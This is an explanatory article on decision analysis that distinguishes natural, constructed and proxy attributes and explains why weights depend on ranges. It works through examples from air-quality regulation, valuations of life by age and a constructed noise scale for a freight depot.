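# Natural, constructed and proxy attributes, and why proxies get too much weight

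## Objectives, attributes and weights

Decision analysis is a family of methods for choosing between options when the decision maker has several objectives and no option is best on all of them. An analyst lists the objectives, picks a scale for each, called an attribute, and scores every option on it. The analyst then asks how much loss on one attribute a gain on another would justify. An attribute may measure the objective directly, or it may be a proxy, which measures something related that is easier to count, such as emissions instead of illness. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, list the tendency to give proxies too much weight among the biases that are hard to correct. The meaning of "too much" depends on how weights are defined.

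Decision analysis began with models of uncertain events and their consequences. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa extended it to several objectives in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). Keeney's *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992) describes an approach in which decision makers settle their objectives first and then look for options that serve them, instead of starting with the options already available.

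### A regulator with figures for emissions

In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on the illness and early death that its rules prevent by reducing fine particles and ozone. In its *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), which accompanied a rule on combustion turbines, the agency said it would keep quantifying emissions "until the Agency is confident enough in the modeling" to value their effects. It argued that its older estimates had given the public a false sense of precision. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* replies that the agency had published ranges and sensitivity tests for decades. The paper also objects that the analysis still states industry's costs in dollars but no longer does so for health benefits, and that this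 biases it towards weaker rules.

Counting the tonnes of a pollutant removed can rank options differently from counting the illnesses prevented. Suppose two rules cost the same. One removes 900 tonnes a year from plants in a sparsely populated area and prevents 20 cases of illness. The other removes 400 tonnes a year upwind of a city and prevents 60 cases. A regulator who compares tonnes would pick the first rule, even though the second prevents three times as many illnesses.

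*Use of Multi-Criteria Analysis in Air Quality Policy* (Phillips and Stock, 2003) describes a similar case from a British workshop, where six specialists compared limits on sulphur dioxide at protected natural sites. Their first scale was the number of sites that complied with the limit. When they started scoring, they noticed that the laxest policies came out best, which none of them wanted, because more sites comply with a loose limit than with a strict one. After much discussion, they replaced the count with the extent to which each policy would reduce damage to the plants.

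### Objectives and attributes

An objective is something the decision maker wants to achieve by making the decision. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) gives three examples for a summer holiday: visiting somewhere unfamiliar, doing outdoor activities and not overspending.

Some objectives matter only because they lead to others. *Value-Focused Thinking* tests each objective by asking, "Why is this objective important?" It is a means objective if the answer points to another objective, and a fundamental objective if the decision maker wants it for its own sake in the decision at hand. In the book's carbon monoxide example, a regulator might aim to reduce emissions, the concentration of the gas in the air, people's exposure to it, or the harm to their health. Each aim is a means to the next. Aiming for a later objective also gives the regulator more options, because cutting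 emissions is only one way to protect health.

The chain has to stop somewhere. Quality of life is a reason to care about what to eat for dinner, but dinner has little influence on it, and most ways to improve it have nothing to do with food. A fundamental objective for a decision should be one that the options affect and that the decision maker can mostly control. The same objective can be fundamental in one decision and a means in a larger one.

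An attribute is a scale that measures how far an option achieves an objective. Keeney and Gregory (2005), in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, distinguish three types. A natural attribute is a scale in general use that measures the objective directly, such as dollars for cost. A constructed attribute is a scale made for the decision, with defined levels that describe the objective directly, such as five written descriptions of how badly a road scheme would disrupt a neighbourhood. A proxy attribute measures the objective only indirectly, through something related to it, such as tonnes of pollutant for illness.

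Even a direct scale involves a value judgement. If the objective is to minimise loss of life, counting deaths treats the death of a ten-year-old and that of an eighty-year-old as equally bad. Counting expected years lost makes the child's death eleven times as bad, based on the figures in *Value-Focused Thinking* of 66 years lost for the child and 6 for the eighty-year-old.

### The additive model

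Once every option has a level on every attribute, the analyst has a table whose columns are in dollars, cases, hectares and so on. Bell, Keeney and Raiffa (1977), in *Conflicting Objectives in Decisions*, call these units incommensurable. The usual way to combine them is the additive model:

V = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ, with w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1

Here V is the overall value of an option, each s is its score on one attribute, and each w is the weight of that attribute. Scores run from 0 at the worst level under consideration to 1 at the best. If value is linear in the attribute, the score is the distance from the worst level divided by the distance from worst to best. For example, if the cheapest option costs £20 million and the most expensive £60 million, an option that costs £35 million scores 25/40, or 0.625.

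Value need not rise linearly with an attribute, and it can even fall past some point. *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) describes planning at Woodward-Clyde Consultants, an engineering firm that measured its staff's training in degrees per person, with one point for a bachelor's degree, two for a master's and three for a doctorate. The firm's value function peaked at 2.25 and then fell quickly, because nobody wanted a company made up entirely of people with doctorates.

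Weights can decide the outcome. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), British government guidance for analysts, works through an example with four criteria and scores out of 100. With weights of 25, 50, 10 and 15 per cent, option A beats option C by 85 to 78.5. With weights of 20, 60, 10 and 10 per cent, C beats A by 83 to 82.5, although the options are the same.

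Adding up in this way assumes that the value of a gain on one attribute does not depend on the level of another. Morton and Fasolo, in *Behavioural decision theory for MCDA*, warn that criteria without this independence can be a serious trap for an analyst. According to *Value-Focused Thinking*, a failure of independence usually means that the list lacks a fundamental objective or has a means objective in place of one. A regulator who scores both tonnes of pollution removed and illnesses prevented has made the second mistake. The value of removing a tonne depends on how many people would have breathed it, and the model counts the same benefit twice.

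When outcomes are uncertain, a utility function, which also reflects the decision maker's attitude to risk, replaces the value function. The best option is then the one with the highest expected (probability-weighted) utility (Keeney, 1975, *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*).

### Why a weight belongs to a range

The range of an attribute is the distance from its worst to its best level in the decision. The worst level scores 0 and the best scores 1, so an attribute's weight is the value of moving across its whole range, relative to moving across the whole range of each other attribute. The weight is a scaling constant and has no meaning until someone has fixed the range.

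Phillips and Stock illustrated the point by asking people at their workshop whether price is important when buying a car. Most said yes. When asked to suppose that the five cars on their shortlist differed by only £200, most said that price no longer mattered much, though many thought it would if the difference were £2,000.

The arithmetic is short. If value is linear, the weight of cost before normalisation (before the analyst rescales the weights to sum to 1) is the worth of saving one pound multiplied by the number of pounds in the range. Halve the range and that weight halves too. Suppose a regulator thinks it worth £100,000 to prevent one case of illness and has four options:

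| Option | Cost | Cases prevented | Value, all four options | Value without D, old weights | Value without D, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £20m | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| B | £35m | 200 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| C | £40m | 150 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| D | £60m | 180 | 0.30 | – | – |

When all four options are included, the cost range is £40 million. The range of illness is 200 cases, which this regulator values at £20 million. The weights are therefore in the ratio 40 to 20, or 2/3 for cost and 1/3 for illness. Option B comes first, which is correct because it prevents £20 million worth of illness for £15 million more than A.

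Option D costs more than B and prevents fewer cases, so dropping it should not change the choice. But D set the upper end of the cost range. Without it, the range shrinks to £20 million, the weight of cost before normalisation falls from 40 to 20, and the two attributes should now get 1/2 each. With those weights, B still ranks first. If the regulator keeps the old weights of 2/3 and 1/3, reasoning that cost is as important as before, A ranks first. The old weights on the new range imply that a case of illness is worth £50,000, half of what the regulator believes it is worth.

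Real analyses use the same rule. In the sulphur dioxide workshop, the cost to the petroleum industry varied by £41 million a year across the policies and the cost to power companies by £110 million. The group valued a pound equally whoever paid it, so it weighted the two cost attributes in the ratio 37 to 100. Woodward-Clyde's planning committee had been less careful when it assigned weights to twelve attributes in 1972. For instance, it gave a weight of 0.12 to retained earnings, measured on a scale from 0 to 8 per cent of fees. Keeney lists as the first shortcoming that the committee did not explicitly consider the ranges when it assigned the weights.

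An analyst can set the ends of an attribute's range from the options themselves or from hypothetical good and bad extremes. Ends taken from real options are easier to picture, but if a new option falls outside the range, the group has to rescore that attribute and raise its weight.

### Swing weighting

Swing weighting is a way of asking for weights that keeps the range in front of the person who answers. It has three steps:

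1. Set out the worst and best levels of every attribute, and ask which move from worst to best (which "swing") matters most. Give that swing 100 points.
2. Compare every other swing with it and give points in proportion, so that a swing worth half as much gets 50.
3. Divide each number by the total, so that the weights sum to 1.

The regulator with four options would compare a fall in cost from £60 million to £20 million with a rise in cases prevented from 0 to 200. The fall in cost is worth twice as much to the regulator, so it gets 100 points and the rise in cases prevented gets 50. The weights are therefore 2/3 and 1/3.

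The answers can be checked against each other. If three swings have 100, 60 and 40 points, the first should be worth exactly as much as the other two together, and a person who doubts that should revise the numbers. A second check turns the weights back into a value trade-off, which Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines as how much one objective must gain to compensate for a lesser achievement on another. When Phillips and Stock did this for their workshop, the weights implied that preventing one death or hospital admission was worth £30,000. Shifting the balance between costs and benefits from 50-50 to 25-75 raised the figure to £90,000, and 75-25 lowered it to £10,000. Some people find such prices easier to judge than points, and a price that looks absurd is a reason to go back to the weights. (This one lumps deaths together with hospital admissions, which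 makes it hard to judge at all.)

Weights based on people's ratings of how important cost or health is may not reflect the range of each attribute. Baron (2000), in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, observes that people readily call health more important than money without paying much attention to how much of either is at issue. He quotes Keeney, who calls this neglect of range "the most common critical mistake". For the same reason, according to *Value-Focused Thinking*, it is meaningless to say that casualties are five times as important as costs, but meaningful to say that preventing one casualty is as desirable as saving five million dollars. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt advise against direct ratings of importance, though they add that swing weights can also respond too little to the range.

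The two questions can produce very different weights. In the sulphur dioxide workshop, the swing in damage to protected plants received 100 points and the swing in human health received 10. The participants were judging how far the five policies differed in their effects on each, and how much they cared about that difference. Few of them would have said that wild plants matter ten times as much as people. Some remained uneasy about health, so the group tested its weight. Health had about 3 per cent of the total weight, and its share would have had to reach about 62 per cent before a different policy ranked first.

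## Choosing between a natural, a constructed and a proxy attribute

Careful weighting cannot correct a badly chosen scale. If the sulphur dioxide workshop had kept its count of compliant sites, it would have put a precise weight on a number that favoured lax limits. Keeney and Gregory wrote *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* because they thought people usually think too little about this choice. *Multi-criteria decision analysis for health technology assessment*, a later review of studies that use these methods to compare medical treatments, counts twenty that mention problems or a lack of guidance in defining criteria and constructing attributes.

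### The three types in published analyses

One analysis can use all three types. Franco and Montibeller (2010), in *Problem Structuring for Multicriteria Decision Analysis Interventions*, describe a client choosing a site for an industrial plant in Brazil. The client wanted low logistic costs, which were measured in US dollars, a natural attribute. The client also wanted skilled labour nearby, which has no general unit, so the analyst constructed a scale from written labels. The best label described a region with plenty of skilled workers from similar plants, and the worst described a site where the plant would have to train all its new employees. The attribute for planning permission was the number of months it would take to process the application. This is a proxy because the client cared about getting permission, and a long wait only suggests that it may not be granted.

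A natural attribute can be hard to observe. *Week 3*, Thompson's slides for a University of Missouri course on managing natural resources, classes the probability of extinction as a natural attribute. No instrument measures that probability, so a biologist has to estimate it with a population model. It still counts as natural because probability is a scale in general use and extinction is what the manager wants to avoid.

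The slides give the Apgar score for newborn babies as an example of a constructed attribute. A doctor or midwife awards 0, 1 or 2 points each for muscle tone, heart rate, reflexes, skin colour and breathing, and adds them up. Hospitals now use the score so widely that it works much like a natural scale, which shows that the line between the two types can shift over time. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) discusses properties of text that depend on the reader's judgement, such as a paper's novelty or the clarity of its prose. Neither has a single accepted measure, so somebody has to construct a scale before a computer can score each text.

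Wildlife managers use many proxies. Thompson's examples include the number of animals taken per hunting permit, as a proxy for how satisfied hunters are, and the share of a species' natural range that a plan preserves, as a proxy for the species' genetic diversity.

Natural and proxy attributes can also sit side by side under one objective. McKay, Pruitt and Covich (2009), in *Monitoring Ecosystem Integrity*, describe a project on 1,250 feet of the Soque River in Georgia, where one aim was to stop the banks from eroding. The team's natural attributes included readings from pins in the bank and repeated surveys of the channel's cross-section. Its proxies included an index of how easily the bank would erode and an evaluation of the stress on it. (McKay and colleagues also class a count of pebbles on the river bed as natural. It looks more like a proxy, since the aim was to protect the bank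 and not the bed.)

### How the objective decides the type

Nobody can tell from a scale alone whether it is a proxy. The answer depends on the objective, and each of these scales is direct for one objective and indirect for another:

| Scale | Objective it measures directly | Objective it only indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Months to process a planning application | Start building soon | Obtain permission |
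| Half-life of a chemical in water | Avoid chemicals that persist | Protect aquatic life |
| Animals taken per hunting permit | Help hunters succeed | Satisfy hunters |
| Share of natural range preserved | Keep the species widespread | Keep the species genetically diverse |

Suppose one site in Brazil would get a decision in 6 months with a 60 per cent chance of approval, and another in 14 months with a 95 per cent chance. The number of months to a decision is the right scale for a client in a hurry, but a client who mainly wants to be sure of the permission would choose the wrong site by using it.

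The half-life of a chemical is the time in which half of it breaks down. *Multiple-Criteria Decision Analysis for Assessments of Chemical Alternatives (MCDA-ACA)*, which sets out a method for comparing chemicals, treats persistence as an objective and gives half-life in water as an example of an attribute. For a regulator whose objective is healthy fish, half-life would be a proxy, and sometimes a poor one, because a long-lived chemical may be harmless and a short-lived one may be very toxic. The method addresses this by treating toxicity and build-up in living things as separate objectives.

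Whether an attribute is natural or a proxy depends on the objective, so an analyst can turn any proxy into a natural attribute by rewriting the objective to match it, for example by changing "reduce illness" to "reduce emissions". This changes the attribute's label without improving the decision. *Value-Focused Thinking* recommends asking why the objective is important. That question reveals the problem, because the only good answer to "why reduce emissions?" is that emissions cause illness or some other harm.

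Franco and Montibeller classify attributes separately by whether the scale measures the objective directly and by whether it is in general use or made for the purpose. A proxy often uses a common unit, such as months. But a specialist constructed the index of bank erosion on the Soque, and it is still an indirect measure. Under the three-way division it is a proxy, because the gap between the scale and the objective is what matters for the decision.

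### Five properties of a good attribute

Keeney and Gregory say that an attribute of any type should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. McKay and colleagues add that it should be relevant.

An attribute is unambiguous if there is a clear relationship between what an option does and the level that describes it. An analyst can test this by asking two people to score the same option, then asking someone who sees only the score what the option does. One of Thompson's examples, a scale from 0 to 5 for the effects of development on wetlands, passes the first test but fails the second. Level 3 means a loss of less than 300 acres of riverside land and less than 300 acres of estuary. Two scorers would agree on it, but someone who sees only the "3" cannot tell whether the scheme destroys 2 acres or 598. Franco and Montibeller say that numbers tend to be less ambiguous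 than words, but these bands are so wide that the numbers do not help much. McKay and colleagues note that decision makers may prefer to keep some ambiguity because it leaves them room to negotiate over controversial issues.

A comprehensive attribute covers every consequence that the options could have. To test for this, the analyst thinks of the best, worst and oddest outcomes and checks that each has a level. Another scale in the slides rates the health of a hemlock stand by mortality and defoliation together. Level 2 is for stands with under 10 per cent mortality and 11 to 20 per cent defoliation, and level 3 is for 11 to 25 per cent mortality and 21 to 50 per cent defoliation. A stand with 5 per cent mortality and 40 per cent defoliation fits no level, though a manager could easily meet one if the trees lose their needles before they die. Franco and Montibeller add that the analyst should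 set the ends of the scale at the best feasible level and the worst acceptable one. Badly set ends distort the value trade-offs, because each weight depends on the range of its scale.

An attribute is direct if its levels describe the consequence the decision maker cares about, which a proxy's levels never do. An analyst can check this by reading a level aloud and seeing whether the listener asks, "And what would that lead to?" For example, someone told that 40 per cent of permits will end in a kill still has to ask whether the hunters will enjoy the season, since some may care more about an uncrowded forest.

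For an attribute to be operational, people must be able to get the information in practice, and the decision maker must be able to make trade-offs with it. A refuge manager who wanted to measure genetic diversity directly would need tissue samples from many animals and a forecast of the gene variants that each plan would save. Even with that forecast, the manager might not know how much money one more variant is worth. The dispute over the US Environmental Protection Agency's decision to stop valuing health benefits is largely about whether the attribute is operational, because the two sides disagree on whether the modelling is reliable enough to use.

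The last property, understandability, applies to the public as well as to the people making the decision. A member of the public who is told an attribute's level should be able to explain it to somebody else and say whether a higher level is better. An index of bank erodibility would fail this test with most landowners, who want to know how many feet of their land the river will take. The scientists on the Soque project first drew up technical measures, then presented them to stakeholder groups and changed them so that decision makers could follow the results.

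Few scales have all five properties. McKay and colleagues observe that scientists tend to want measures that are relevant, comprehensive and direct, while decision makers care more that they are clear, practical and easy to understand. When a scientist proposes a better model and an official asks for a simpler number, each may be defending a property the other has neglected.

### The order in which to try the types

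Keeney and Gregory's paper also presents a decision model for selecting among the three types. McKay and colleagues, who base their own procedure on the paper, give the order as natural, then constructed, then proxy. Franco and Montibeller, who also draw on it, arrive at the same order through two rules. A direct attribute is usually better than a proxy, and a natural attribute is typically better than a constructed one if it gives decision makers a clear way to assess the options. They also recommend splitting an objective before giving up on direct measurement. Together, the advice amounts to four steps:

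1. Look for a natural attribute that measures the objective directly, and check it against the five properties.
2. If there is none, or if people cannot judge the options clearly with it, consider a constructed attribute.
3. If no single direct scale will do, split the objective into parts and start again at step 1 for each part.
4. Use a proxy for whatever is left.

In the second step, a constructed scale can turn out to be better than a natural one. Decibels measure noise directly, but a town council may find it hard to say how much it would pay to reduce noise from 62 decibels to 55. A short description of what residents would hear indoors with the windows shut could be easier to judge.

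Splitting a broad objective often works because it contains several narrower ones. Nobody could have scored the "benefits of the site" in Brazil on one scale. The client's list divided them into skilled labour, access to logistic services, efficient maintenance and planning permission, and at least skilled labour could then have a direct scale. Franco and Montibeller warn against splitting too far. Every new part needs its own weight, and more parts make it more likely that two of them count the same benefit.

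A constructed attribute takes time, because decision makers and experts have to agree on the levels and then somebody has to judge which level each option would reach. The work is worth doing when the objective could change the ranking and no measurable quantity tracks it closely. It may be wasted if the objective hardly affects the result. In the sulphur dioxide workshop, health would have needed most of the total weight before a different policy came first, so a week spent refining the health scale would probably not have changed the choice of policy.

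A proxy is acceptable when its relation to the objective is well known and roughly the same for every option. Suppose all the options are filters for the same chimney. Each tonne removed would have reached the same people, so the filter that removes the most tonnes also prevents the most illness. The two rules in the earlier example do not meet this condition. The rule for remote plants removes 45 tonnes for every case of illness it prevents, while the rule for plants upwind of a city removes fewer than 7, so no single value per tonne could be right for both.

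### What a count of deaths takes for granted

Natural attributes are the first choice, but they also involve value judgements. One example is whether to count deaths or years of life lost, which US regulators have argued over for more than twenty years.

They usually start with the value of a statistical life, which is the total people will pay for small reductions in risk that add up to one death prevented. If 100,000 people would each pay $120 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, the value is $12 million. The Environmental Protection Agency traditionally applied one such value to people of all ages. But in an analysis of Clear Skies, the Bush administration's early-2000s plan to reduce air pollution, the agency valued older people's lives at 37 per cent less than younger people's. According to the Center for Effective Government's *Graham Advises Agencies on Valuing Lives of Seniors*,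 the values were $2.3 million for each older person and $3.7 million for each younger one.

Kniesner and Viscusi (2024), in *A Tale of the Tails*, report that people over 65 made up 76 per cent of the deaths that the plan would prevent. A 37 per cent discount on those lives removes about 28 per cent of the total value of the lives saved. They put the threshold for the discount at 65, while accounts from 2003 put it at 70. The discount came from a British survey, and they object that incomes, pensions and health insurance differ between Britain and the United States, and that some of the survey's estimates were not statistically significant.

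Older people's groups protested. On May 7, 2003, Christine Todd Whitman, who ran the agency, announced that it would stop using the discount, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Administration Policy Shows No Respect For Seniors*. John Graham, the White House official in charge of reviewing regulations, then advised against adjusting the value of a life for age. In his memorandum, quoted in an article from the Federalist Society, he recommended that analysts present two sets of results, one using the value of a life and one using the value of a year of life.

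Graham also argued that age adjustments could favour older people. *Activists question analysis calculating benefit by age*, in the Lawrence Journal-World, gives the example of an agency proposal that valued a year of life at $172,000 for people under 65 and $434,000 for those of 65 and over. Environmentalists answered that the method multiplies the higher figure by fewer years. A rough calculation with the life expectancies in Kniesner and Viscusi's paper supports them, giving $6.7 million for a forty-year-old with 39 years left and $5.0 million for a seventy-five-year-old with 11.6 years left.

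Age came back in 2023, when the agency estimated the damage done by greenhouse gases. It divided the value of a life by the years that a person of about 40 can expect to live, which gave roughly $326,000 a year, and multiplied this by the years left at each age. Kniesner and Viscusi compare the results with estimates from the labour market, which economists derive from the extra pay that workers accept for dangerous jobs. In millions of 2022 dollars, the value of preventing one death is:

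| Age | Every death counts equally | Every year counts equally | Labour market estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.6 | 18.6 | about 6 |
| 40 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 14.0 |
| 60 | 12.6 | 7.2 | 10.6 |
| 80 | 12.6 | 2.8 | – |

Kniesner and Viscusi think the agency made two mistakes. It ignored discounting, the practice of counting benefits further in the future for less. The standard formula is

value of a year = r × value of a life / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ᴸ)

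where r is the discount rate and L is the expected number of years left. With the agency's own figures and a rate of 3 per cent, it gives about $555,000 a year instead of $326,000. The agency also used the same value for a year at every age, although the labour market estimates rise until people are in their mid-fifties. Kniesner and Viscusi themselves favour one value of life for all ages in most cases. They would count years where a policy extends life only briefly, as a new drug for terminally ill patients might.

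The labour market estimates measure how much extra pay workers accept for risks to themselves. A government may have reasons to value lives equally that do not depend on pay, so the estimates do not settle whether it should.

The choice of attribute can change which kinds of rules a government favors. Kniesner and Viscusi report that if analysts weight each death by the years of life lost, with a death in a car crash as the standard, the cost of saving a life through environmental rules more than doubles, and in some cases triples. This is because those rules mostly protect older people. The cost hardly changes for rules on transport and workplace safety. A government that switched from counting deaths to counting years would therefore have a reason to shift effort from clean air to road safety, even without new evidence about either.

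Adding up effects in dollars also hides a judgement, that a dollar is equally important whoever gains or loses it. The 2023 revision of the White House's guidelines for regulatory analysis said that it was generally not enough to show that a rule left the relevant groups no worse off overall, and told analysts to describe each option's benefits and costs for each group.

Splitting the objective can make such judgements explicit. An analyst can treat deaths among children, working-age adults and older people as three attributes and ask the decision makers to weight them. Equal weights per death give the same result as counting deaths, and weights proportional to the years of life left give the same result as counting years of life lost. The decision makers may find the question unpleasant, but they answer it themselves instead of leaving it to whoever chose the unit.

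### What a proxy saves and what it leaves to the decision maker

McKay and colleagues note that people often use proxies because they are easier to measure or understand. The data may already exist, as they do for hunting permits. Experts can also forecast a proxy using only knowledge from their own field. An engineer can work out from a filter's specifications how many tonnes of pollutant it will remove, but needs an epidemiologist to estimate how many people will stay healthy as a result.

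A proxy is also easier to check after the decision. One use of an attribute, according to Thompson, is to let managers compare the outcome they predicted with the one they got. A meter in the chimney shows whether emissions fell by 400 tonnes, but the number of illnesses prevented always comes from a model, because nobody can identify the 60 people who did not fall ill. Scoring an option on a constructed scale takes judgement, so a hostile reader can dispute every score. An agency that expects to defend its decision in court therefore has reason to prefer a meter reading.

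Despite these savings, a proxy makes the decision maker's question harder. To weight a range of 500 tonnes against a range of £20 million, a minister has to guess how much of the pollutant people will breathe, how many of them will fall ill, and how badly, and then judge what avoiding the illness is worth. The epidemiologist could have answered the factual part. With a proxy, the minister answers it alone, usually without noticing, and the guess becomes part of the weight. A reader of the finished analysis cannot tell whether a low weight on emissions means that the minister cares little about illness or believes that the pollutant is mostly harmless.

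The guess is also hard to avoid when somebody else has chosen the scales. *Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models* notes that decision makers are often given a list of attributes with no chance to consider their fundamental objectives. The paper explores a way to separate predictions from preferences. The decision maker first names the objectives, then builds a model that predicts performance on each one from the listed attributes, and states preferences only over the objectives. Because the predictions are written down, an expert can correct them.

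When people judge options by a proxy attribute, they have to guess how the proxy relates to the outcome they care about, and their mistakes may not cancel out. In *Preferences for Proxy Attributes*, Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues (1987) found that nearly all their subjects gave the proxy too much weight. A constructed attribute leaves the forecasting to experts, who have to say which of the described outcomes each option would produce.

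## Building a constructed attribute

Before experts can judge which outcome an option would produce, somebody has to describe the possible outcomes. Keeney and Nair (1976) report an early case in *Evaluating Potential Nuclear Power Plant Sites in the Pacific Northwest*. A group of public utilities in Washington state wanted a site for a nuclear plant, and screening had left nine candidates. The team could measure cost in dollars, but it had no unit for damage to plants and wildlife, so two ecologists wrote a nine-level scale. At level 0, the plant takes a square mile of land that is entirely farmed or built up. At level 8, it destroys a square mile of virgin forest, the local wetlands or the habitat of a local endangered species.

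### The procedure

1. State what the objective covers and what it leaves to other objectives.
2. List what varies between the possible outcomes.
3. Write a few levels, each as a concrete description of an outcome.
4. Fix the end points so that the scale spans all the options.
5. Give the same cases to two people separately and check that they choose the same levels.
6. Assess the value of each level separately.

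The ecologists built their scale from three things that varied between sites: native timber or sagebrush, habitats of rare species, and productive wetlands. Even the best level on the scale includes the loss of a square mile of land, because the plant needs land at any site.

The team also avoided building scales it did not need. It began with about thirty possible objectives and kept six, dropping effects that were small, unlikely or much the same at every site. For example, it dropped the money lost through harm to fish because that loss was at most $500,000 a year, while the plant would cost $200 million to $300 million a year.

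### A scale for noise at home

Suppose a council is choosing a layout for a freight depot next to a housing estate. One of its objectives is to limit how much the noise disturbs people at home. Decibels are only a proxy for disturbance. *Noise*, the British government's planning guidance, says that there is no simple relationship between the level of noise and its impact. The impact also depends on the time of day, the number of separate noises, their pitch and how quiet the area is otherwise. Even the usual standard for bedrooms sets two limits. According to Bracknell Forest Council's *Noise guidance note for planning applications*, the noise should average no more than 30 decibels over the night and exceed 45 decibels no more than ten times.

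The council decides that the objective covers sleep, conversation and being able to open the windows, and leaves illness to a separate health objective. The outcomes vary in how often people wake, whether they have to shut the windows and whether they have to speak up. Bracknell's note has some useful descriptions to borrow, such as turning up the television. The council ends up with five levels:

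| Level | What happens in a typical home in the nearest street | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Noise wakes people several times a night on four or more nights a week, even with the windows shut | 0 |
| 2 | Noise wakes people once a night on four or more nights a week, even with the windows shut | 0.15 |
| 3 | People sleep through on four or more nights a week, but only with the windows shut | 0.5 |
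| 4 | People sleep with the windows open, but turn up the television or raise their voices on most days | 0.85 |
| 5 | People can hear the depot through open windows, but change nothing because of it | 1 |

The scale's end points come from the quietest and loudest layouts. Residents would hear even the quietest one, so the best level has to describe audible noise. The loudest would wake them several times a night, so the worst level has to describe that.

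The phrase "four or more nights a week" came from the test with two people. In the first draft, level 2 was "noise often wakes people". Two officers separately considered a street where lorries wake residents twice a week. One chose level 2 and the other level 3, because they understood "often" differently. With the new wording, both chose level 3. The test checks whether the scale is unambiguous, one of Keeney and Gregory's five properties.

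To assess the values, the council sets the worst level at 0 and the best at 1, then compares improvements. Its members judge that going from level 1 to level 3 is worth as much as going from level 3 to level 5, which puts level 3 at 0.5. They think going from level 1 to level 2 is worth only 30 per cent as much as going from level 1 to level 3, which puts level 2 at 0.15, because people who wake once on most nights are still short of sleep. A similar comparison puts level 4 at 0.85. The biggest gains come from sleeping through the night and from being able to open the windows.

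Some people find it hard to give numbers. Montibeller (2018), in *Behavioral Challenges in Policy Analysis with Conflicting Objectives*, describes a method that helped with this in a project on animal diseases for Defra, the British environment ministry. Officials compared the five levels of a public concern scale in pairs and described each difference in value in words, such as "very weak". A program called Macbeth then calculated scores that fitted all their answers and let them adjust a score within limits.

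### Why equal steps can give the wrong answer

Spacing the five levels evenly, at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, skips the last step. Suppose the council has four layouts, with extra costs from nothing to £10 million. It thinks going from level 1 to level 5 is worth £10 million, so noise and cost each get a weight of 0.5.

| Layout | Extra cost | Noise level | Overall value, assessed scores | Overall value, equal steps |
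|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open yard | £0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Low fence | £2m | 2 | 0.475 | 0.525 |
| High wall | £8m | 4 | 0.525 | 0.475 |
| Enclosed yard | £10m | 5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

With the assessed scores, the high wall ranks first and the low fence last. With equal steps, the fence ranks first and the wall last, because the scores no longer match what the council thinks each improvement is worth. The council values the quiet that the wall brings at £8.5 million, which is more than the wall costs, but equal steps put it at only £7.5 million. They also put the fence's small improvement at £2.5 million, when the council values it at £1.5 million.

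Equal steps are sometimes right. Montibeller helped two United Nations agencies rank types of dried food by the risks they pose. One attribute was the amount of illness and death from past outbreaks. To treat all patients equally, the group made value proportional to that amount. But the numbers from 1 to 5 on the noise scale only put the levels in order.

In an additive model, the scores must rank the levels in order of preference, and the difference between two scores must reflect how strongly the decision maker prefers one level to the other. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) points to several published analyses that justify an additive model without mentioning the assumption about differences.

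### Scales that have come to feel natural

The American anaesthetist Virginia Apgar published her score for newborn babies in 1953. The Apgar score is based on short written descriptions, though hospitals now treat it much like a natural scale. For heart rate, a baby gets 0 points for no heartbeat, 1 for a rate below 100 beats a minute and 2 for a faster one. For colour, a baby gets 0 points for being blue or pale all over, 1 for a pink body with blue hands and feet, and 2 for being pink all over. Staff usually score the baby one minute after birth and again at five minutes.

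The Apgar total treats every point as equal. A score of 9 can mean that the baby has blue hands and feet, which is common in healthy newborns, or that its heart is beating too slowly, which needs attention. After years of use, a midwife may read a 9 much as she reads a temperature, without thinking about Apgar's decision to give colour as many points as the heart. The equal weighting matters little when the aim is to spot babies who need help quickly, but it matters more if a hospital compares two methods of delivery by their average scores, because the average depends on the points being equally valuable.

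The disability-adjusted life year, which the United Nations agencies used to measure illness and death from outbreaks, is another example Montibeller gives of a constructed attribute. It adds the years people lose by dying early to the years they live in poor health, with each year of poor health weighted by its severity. It is constructed because somebody had to decide how bad a year of blindness is compared with a year of life lost, though health agencies use it so routinely that it can look like a natural unit.

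### Common faults and how to spot them

The quickest scale to write is "high, medium, low" with no descriptions. An officer who lives beside a motorway might call a depot's noise medium when a colleague from a quiet village would call it high. Even if both say "medium", nobody can tell whether they expect the same level of noise. If they rate three layouts, they may well call one high, one medium and one low, however little the layouts differ. Montibeller criticises a related trend of analysts asking policy makers to judge options directly on poorly defined attributes. Montibeller argues that this may be acceptable for a private decision, but that a public one needs a visible link between the evidence and the values.

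Another fault is to mix two objectives in one level. The worst level in Bracknell Forest Council's table combines regular loss of sleep with loss of appetite and "medically definable harm". Suppose a depot wakes people every night but makes no one ill. One scorer would choose the worst level because people lose sleep, and another would choose the next-worst because nobody is ill. If the council also had an attribute for health, it would count the illness twice. The table also attaches an instruction to each level, such as "avoid" or "prevent". Such instructions are useful in a planning rule, but in a decision analysis they would settle how bad a level is before anyone had compared it with the cost of doing better.

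Two measurements can belong to the same objective. Keeney and Nair recorded both the percentage of a stream's salmon that would be lost and the number of salmon in the stream. Each stream has its own line of fish, so losing 2,000 salmon is worse in a stream that has only 2,000 than in one that has 50,000.

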